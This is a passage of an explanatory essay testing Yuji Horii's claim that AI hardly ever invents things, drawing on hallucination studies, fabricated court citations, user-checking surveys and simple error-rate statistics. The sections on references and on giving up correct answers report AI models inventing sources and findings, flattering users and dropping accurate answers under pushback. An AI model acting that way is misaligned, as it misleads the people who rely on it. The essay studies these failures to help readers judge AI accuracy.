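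Nearly half of the 50 quirks had practically disappeared from the newer models. They lasted about 16 months on average, but some disappeared much sooner. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic, for example, about six weeks after researchers first described the problem. The newest models hardly ever cited papers that don't exist. But three of the quirks had become worse, including the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

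The 16-month average appears to cover only the weaknesses that disappeared. More than half did not, so the average doesn't show that a typical weakness is gone by then. About 60% were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. Stereotyped descriptions of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

Testing models on widely cited quirks probably makes progress look faster than it is. Developers read the same papers and can train against the examples in them. A model may also have learned from the many web pages on the question that "strawberry" contains three r's, and still miscount the letters of an ordinary word. An AI calling Yuji Horii a Nintendo employee has not been discussed as widely, so a company would have no particular reason to fix that error. If current models get his employer right, it is because they have become better at such questions in general.

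### Invented references

References are a good test of invention because anyone can check whether a paper exists. A year before TechInsider's report, researchers at Deakin University in Australia had asked ChatGPT to write six literature reviews on depression, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. Mallett (2025), in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*, gives the results for the 176 references it produced:

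| Reference | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 19.9% |
| Real, but with errors | 64 | 36.4% |
| Real and correct | 77 | 43.8% |

ChatGPT made up a fifth of the references, not more than half, as one would think from the headline. The errors in the real ones included wrong dates and page numbers, which are a nuisance but don't stop a reader from finding the paper.

Most of the invented references came with a DOI, a code that links to a published paper. Of these codes, 64% led to real papers on unrelated topics, and the rest led nowhere. A reader who didn't open the link might never discover that the reference was false.

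The Deakin result and the Stanford result don't contradict each other. Mallett names ChatGPT but not the model behind it. Since academic work takes months to publish, the model was probably older than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released only that August. The Stanford finding concerns the newest models of late 2026. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT could search the web in the Deakin experiment, which would make a large difference to a task like this.

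Such delays are common in research on AI. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo accounted for 57% of them. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model's developer had withdrawn it or would withdraw it within two years of the paper's publication. A third of the papers that cited Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after Anthropic retired it.

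Published error rates therefore often describe models that few people still use. A newspaper that reports such a rate in the present tense makes current chatbots sound worse than they are. Horii's impression is more up to date, because he uses whichever model the company offers that day.

Web search doesn't remove the problem, because a chatbot can still misuse a real page. Voss cites October 2026 research by the marketing firm First Page Sage, which found that on the three lowest-ranked chatbots, a cited source was more likely to be wrong than the answer. It also found less hallucination in chatbots that declined more often.

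### Why the court cases keep coming

Lawyers seem to be submitting more invented court decisions, though the number should be falling if the newest models have nearly stopped inventing references. According to Voss, a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations made up by AI by June 2026, compared with about 200 a year earlier. In one of them, a court fined two attorneys more than $110,000 for briefs with 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

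The numbers are running totals, which can't go down, but they imply about 1,400 new cases in a year, several times as many as in all previous years combined.

The number of errors can rise even as the error rate falls, if use grows fast enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and 5% of them, or 500, contain a made-up case. If they use it for 100,000 filings the next year and the share drops to 2%, there will be 2,000 such filings, four times as many, even though the error rate fell by more than half.

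Some of the lawyers probably also used older or cheaper models, and months can pass before a judge notices the errors in a filing. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, so they are likely to catch a larger share of fabrications. All of this could be true even if the newest models have not got worse.

Each of these filings also got past a person who could have looked the case up. As models improve, people may check less. A lawyer who found a false citation in every second draft would check every citation, but one who had used fifty drafts without a problem might stop. The few remaining errors would then be more likely to reach the court. The consulting firm Deloitte had a similar failure outside the courts. In October 2025, its Australian branch refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 it had charged for a government report, after readers found invented academic references and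 a made-up quotation in it.

Court filings are weak evidence about Horii's experience. The tracker counts bad filings but not the far larger number of questions that people ask chatbots, so nobody can calculate an error rate from it. A person could therefore have good reason to say that AI hardly ever makes things up, even in a month when dozens of lawyers had to apologise for its fabrications.

Companies may also be held liable for the errors that remain. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich found Google directly liable for harmful hallucinations in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Voss, the court treated the summary as Google's "own statement" rather than a search result, so Google could not rely on the protection that search engines have long had for other people's pages. Under that reasoning, one false statement that harms someone can be enough for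 liability, however rarely the product makes them. Holmen's complaint in Norway relies instead on the rule that personal data must be accurate.

### Giving up a correct answer

A study backed by UNESCO and University College London examined how 15 AI models handle questions about climate change. All of them abandoned accurate answers after users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). Accuracy fell to 33.8% when the questions called for an analysis of climate policy.

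Because the headline says "eventually", a model that gives way once after long pressure counts among the 15 just as much as one that gives way at the first objection. The result shows that the weakness is widespread, but not how often an ordinary user would run into it. The policy figure is also hard to compare with a hallucination rate, because an analysis can be wrong by being incomplete or out of date.

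In this kind of error, unlike the Nintendo answer, the user supplies the falsehood and the model accepts it. If someone insisted that Horii works for Nintendo, a chatbot that had correctly named Armor Project might apologise and agree, and the user would have no reason to notice the mistake.

Researchers call a chatbot's habit of trying to please people *sycophancy*. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because users complained that the chatbot was enthusiastic about any idea, including harmful ones. The company admitted it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training, which taught the model to please people.

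The evidence on whether sycophancy is getting worse is mixed. In the Stanford retest, it was one of three weaknesses that had grown. But *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, and less likely to reinforce a user's delusions. For that study, two research assistants and GPT-5 graded 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o was notorious for flattery, so ChatGPT-5 could flatter people less than ChatGPT-4o did and still flatter them more than the models of 2023 did. The Stanford retest also covers many more models, some released long after ChatGPT-5.

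*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) ran the same small tests on models from four years of releases. It found that whether a model held its position under pressure depended on its generation, and how it did so depended on the company that built it. The results for the 15 models in the climate study may therefore be a poor guide to later models.

Horii praised the use of AI for consultations, where sycophancy matters most. A person talking over a plan wants to hear that it is good, and a chatbot that agrees has not obviously made anything up. If it justifies its agreement by falsely claiming, for example, that most people who quit their jobs to write novels succeed, the user may welcome the claim and never check it.

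*LLM Spirals of Delusion* also found that the same models behaved very differently when tested through an API, a connection for software, than through the app or website that people use. Nearly all automated tests use an API. The paper measured sycophancy and delusion rather than factual errors, so the difference in factual errors may not be as large. But Artificial Analysis also tests models through APIs, and its scores may not match what Horii sees when he opens ChatGPT.

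### English scores and Japanese questions

Artificial Analysis says the set of tests behind its ranking, which includes AA-Omniscience, is primarily in English. This could matter for Horii's questions in Japanese, since GPT-4o's error rate in *FactNet* depended heavily on the language. No 2026 comparison of hallucination rates in Japanese and English was found, so the size of the gap in current models is unknown.

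Artificial Analysis does test models in Japanese and fifteen other languages, with about 400 questions in each. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, and the company reports only how many a model gets right. A model could correctly pick "Armor Project" as Horii's employer from a list of four, but still invent an employer if someone asked in Japanese without giving any options.

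## What one user's experience can show

No published test measures how a chatbot app answers Horii's own questions, which he presumably asks in Japanese. His experience could therefore add something to the test results, provided he can tell when an answer is false.

### Catching an error about yourself

Horii could certainly tell that the Nintendo answer was false, because it was about him. He has given two different ages for when he bought his first computer, but he wouldn't forget which company employed him.

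Sam Illingworth (2026) describes a similar case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. In April 2026 he asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack, and Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with two community groups, one for people with mental health needs and one for asylum seekers and refugees, and analysed what the participants wrote about environmental change in their poems. They didn't study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. Claude also got the year of publication wrong.

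Illingworth says he noticed only because the paper was his. The summary was well written, and an exact figure makes a sentence look as if someone has checked it. Like the Nintendo answer, the summary would have convinced almost any other reader.

One such catch proves that a model can make this kind of error. Illingworth was using the best Claude model of the time, so a leading model was still inventing research findings four months before Horii's remark appeared. But neither man's story can show how often this happens, because measuring that requires counting the correct answers as well.

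Horii doesn't say whether he has asked an AI about his employer again. If he has, and it named Armor Project, he could directly compare two answers to the same question from different times, having judged both himself. That would still be only one question, about a man who is much better documented than most people.

### What 50 correct answers would prove

Suppose Horii has carefully checked 50 answers and found nothing false. If p is the share of all answers that are false, and errors occur independently of one another, the chance of such a run is:

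(1 − p)⁵⁰

If an AI gets 1% of its answers wrong, the chance that 50 answers in a row are all correct is about 61%, so such a run would be unremarkable. At an error rate of 3%, the chance is about 22%. At 6% it is 4.5%, and statisticians usually reject a possibility that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. So 50 correct answers are good evidence against an error rate above 6%, but a user can't tell from them whether the rate is 1% or 3%.

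A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same limit without calculating powers. After n answers with no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the 5% threshold, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) when p is small, and e⁻³ is about 0.05.

People call this a 95% limit because, if many people calculated limits this way from their own samples, at least 95% of those limits would be at or above the true error rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that Horii's chatbot has an error rate below 6%.

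At an error rate of 6%, someone who asked ten questions a day would get a false answer roughly every other day. Few people would call that "hardly ever", but 50 correct answers in a row are barely enough to rule it out. Horii's phrase also suggests that he still sees an occasional error. With one error in 50 answers, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 9%.

All this assumes that he notices every error. If he notices only half of them, 50 answers in which he finds nothing wrong are worth about as much as 25 that he checked perfectly, and the limit doubles to about 12%. In general it is 3 divided by the number of answers and by the share of errors he notices:

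| Answers with no error noticed | Notices every error | Notices half | Notices one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 12% | about 60% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |

A regular user can easily read 1,000 AI answers in a year. If Horii has read that many and noticed nothing wrong, the error rate on his questions is probably low, even if he misses most errors. But any estimate of how low depends on a guess about how many errors he misses, and he has no way to count those.

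The evidence is also much weaker for the first half of his sentence, "It doesn't matter what I ask it". Suppose his 50 answers covered ten subjects, with five on each. Five correct answers about cooking would be consistent with an error rate of up to 45% on cooking questions. (The rule of three gives 60%, but it is inaccurate for samples this small.) To support a claim about every subject, he would need a large sample from each.

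Answers from the same conversation are also weaker evidence of a chatbot's accuracy. A chatbot that has found a good page on a subject may answer ten follow-up questions correctly from it, but that is little indication of how it would do on the next subject.

### How many errors a user notices

Users notice some chatbot errors without checking for them. If a chatbot invents a menu option in a computer program, the user will look for it and fail to find it. But a reader will probably never discover a false date in an answer about medieval history unless they look it up or already know the subject.

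Good writing can also make up for false information in users' eyes. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that answered correctly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

The users may still have noticed the errors. The two chatbots differed in style as well as accuracy, so people could have marked the less accurate one down for its false statements and then marked it up by the same amount for writing well. Whether or not they noticed the errors, a user's overall opinion of a chatbot is a poor measure of its accuracy. Horii's remark is an overall opinion, and he may partly like how well the answers are put together. In November 2025 he praised how logical ChatGPT was. Style is unlikely to explain the change he describes, though, because ChatGPT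 already wrote fluently when it came out in 2022.

A friendly manner can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each sent it one question from a prepared list and got an answer containing false information, some of it absurd, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who got the answer in a more conversational style were more likely to find it credible.

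Every participant got false information, so the experiment can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more willing to believe true answers, though it probably does. Horii wants players to treat Chatty Slimey as a friend. If they do, they may notice fewer of its errors, and more players may come to agree with him that AI "hardly ever makes things up."

#### How often people check

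Liao and Sundar also tried several ways of getting people to check the answer. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong made no difference by itself. Other participants got a button that checked the answer against evidence. Some had to press it, and others could choose whether to, which nearly half of them did. Trust fell only among the participants who pressed the button.

Fewer people would probably check in everyday use, where there is usually no such button and the user has to find and read a source. In an April 2026 survey by the security company F-Secure (2026), 29.9% of users said they regularly check a chatbot's answers, 34.6% only sometimes, and 35.5% rarely or never. Yet 89.5% said checking was fully or mostly their own responsibility.

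Clear Spark Digital's *Nearly 80% of Americans Make Decisions Based on AI* (2026) surveyed 2,127 US adults in the same month and used a stricter standard. Only 17.4% of AI users said they always verify the answers, while 78.5% of everyone surveyed had made a real-life decision based on information from AI. The two surveys' results are consistent, since fewer people always verify answers than regularly do so. F-Secure sells security products and Clear Spark Digital is a marketing firm, so both have an interest in the subject. But people tend to exaggerate their good habits, so the true shares of people who verify answers may be even lower.

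The surveys measure how many people check answers, but the calculation above depends on the share of errors that one person notices. Someone who checks "sometimes" may check the answers that look odd. That would catch more errors than checking at random, but it would still miss answers like the Nintendo one, which didn't look odd.

Asking more users wouldn't solve this problem. If a million people who rarely check its answers all say that AI hardly ever makes things up, they have mostly shown that its errors are hard to notice. Averaging many opinions evens out random differences between people, but not mistakes they share.

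### Why "anymore" is easier to support

A user who misses many errors can still be right that they have become less common. Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers to Horii were false a few years ago and 4% are false now, and that he has always noticed half of the errors. He would have noticed errors in 10% of answers then and 2% now. Both figures are too low, but he would correctly conclude that the error rate had fallen to a fifth of what it was. A drop from five noticed errors in every 50 answers to one is also hard to miss.

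Horii's experience can show how much the chatbot has improved only if he still notices the same share of its errors as before. If that share fell from half to a quarter while the actual rate of false answers fell from 20% to 4%, he would see the rate drop from 10% to 1%. He would think false answers had become ten times rarer, when they had become five times rarer.

There are reasons to think the share has fallen. Illingworth says that chatbots have more or less stopped giving him references that don't exist, which agrees with Horii. But he also says that as mistakes become rarer, people stop looking for them. In the errors he gets now, the source is real but the summary overstates it, for instance by reporting a correlation as a cause. These errors are harder to catch than invented references, because the reader has to read the paper instead of just searching for its title.

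Illingworth cites a 2025 study that compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models made broader generalisations than those in the originals. For 100 medical articles, summaries by three of the models were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations as summaries by experts. Newer models mostly did worse than older ones, although the Claude models stayed close to the texts.

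Researchers could count an exaggerated summary as a hallucination, but most people wouldn't say the chatbot had made something up, and Horii may not have been thinking of such errors. If invention has become rare but exaggeration hasn't, his remark could be true about invention and still make the answers seem more trustworthy than they are.

Illingworth now asks for the original source of every number and statement he means to repeat, and opens it himself. He says this takes about two minutes. Horii could reasonably test his impression the same way, if he checked a random selection of answers as well as those that seem doubtful.

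### A historian with the opposite impression

Shoichi Inoue, director-general of the International Research Center for Japanese Studies in Kyoto, published a short column, *Greetings from the Outskirts of Kyoto vol.66*, on 31 July 2026, less than a month before GamesRadar+ reported Horii's remark. He begins by saying that AI seems "given to lying". He heard this from a historian friend who asks AI about historical questions that specialists have not yet properly explored. Inoue (2026) writes that the AI answers fluently and confidently, and that it invents sources and archival documents.

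The column is weaker evidence than Horii's remark in one respect, because Inoue is passing on someone else's experience. It also has the same gaps, since Inoue doesn't name the product or say when his friend used it or how many questions the friend asked. People also complain about bad answers more readily than they mention good ones. Inoue's suggestion that AI can't say "I don't know" is wrong as a general claim, because several current models often decline difficult questions when told to do so if unsure.

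Still, both men could be describing the same chatbot accurately. Suppose it gives false answers to 1% of questions on well-known subjects and 20% of questions on little-studied ones. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two users would be large for any chatbot that does much worse on obscure subjects:

| User | Well-known subjects | Little-studied subjects | False answers overall |
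|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with everyday questions | 95% of questions | 5% of questions | about 2% |
| A historian doing research | 5% of questions | 95% of questions | about 19% |

The first user gets a false answer about once in 50 questions and the second nearly once in five. If each asked 1,000 questions instead of 50, they would know their own rates more exactly but disagree just as much. A larger sample reduces the effect of luck but not the effect of which questions each user chooses. The rule of three, applied to Horii's answers, therefore gives a limit only for the kinds of questions he asks.

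The historian's questions are among the hardest to put to a language model. If specialists have hardly studied an event, the training data will contain little about it, and a web search may find nothing useful because many archives are not online. Often the correct answer is that nobody knows, but the historian has asked for an explanation and evidence.

A historian is also unusually likely to notice when the AI invents something. He will want to read any document it mentions, because his work depends on it, and if the document is invented, he will find out when he asks the archive for it. Horii has no such reason to check most of what the AI tells him. So the historian probably gets more false answers than Horii and also notices a larger share of them, which makes their impressions differ more than the error rates they encounter.

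Inoue proposes that scholars collect examples of AI's falsehoods from different branches of the humanities. This would help people know what to check by showing what kinds of things models invent in each field. To show how often models invent things, contributors would also have to record the questions that AI answered correctly or declined to answer.
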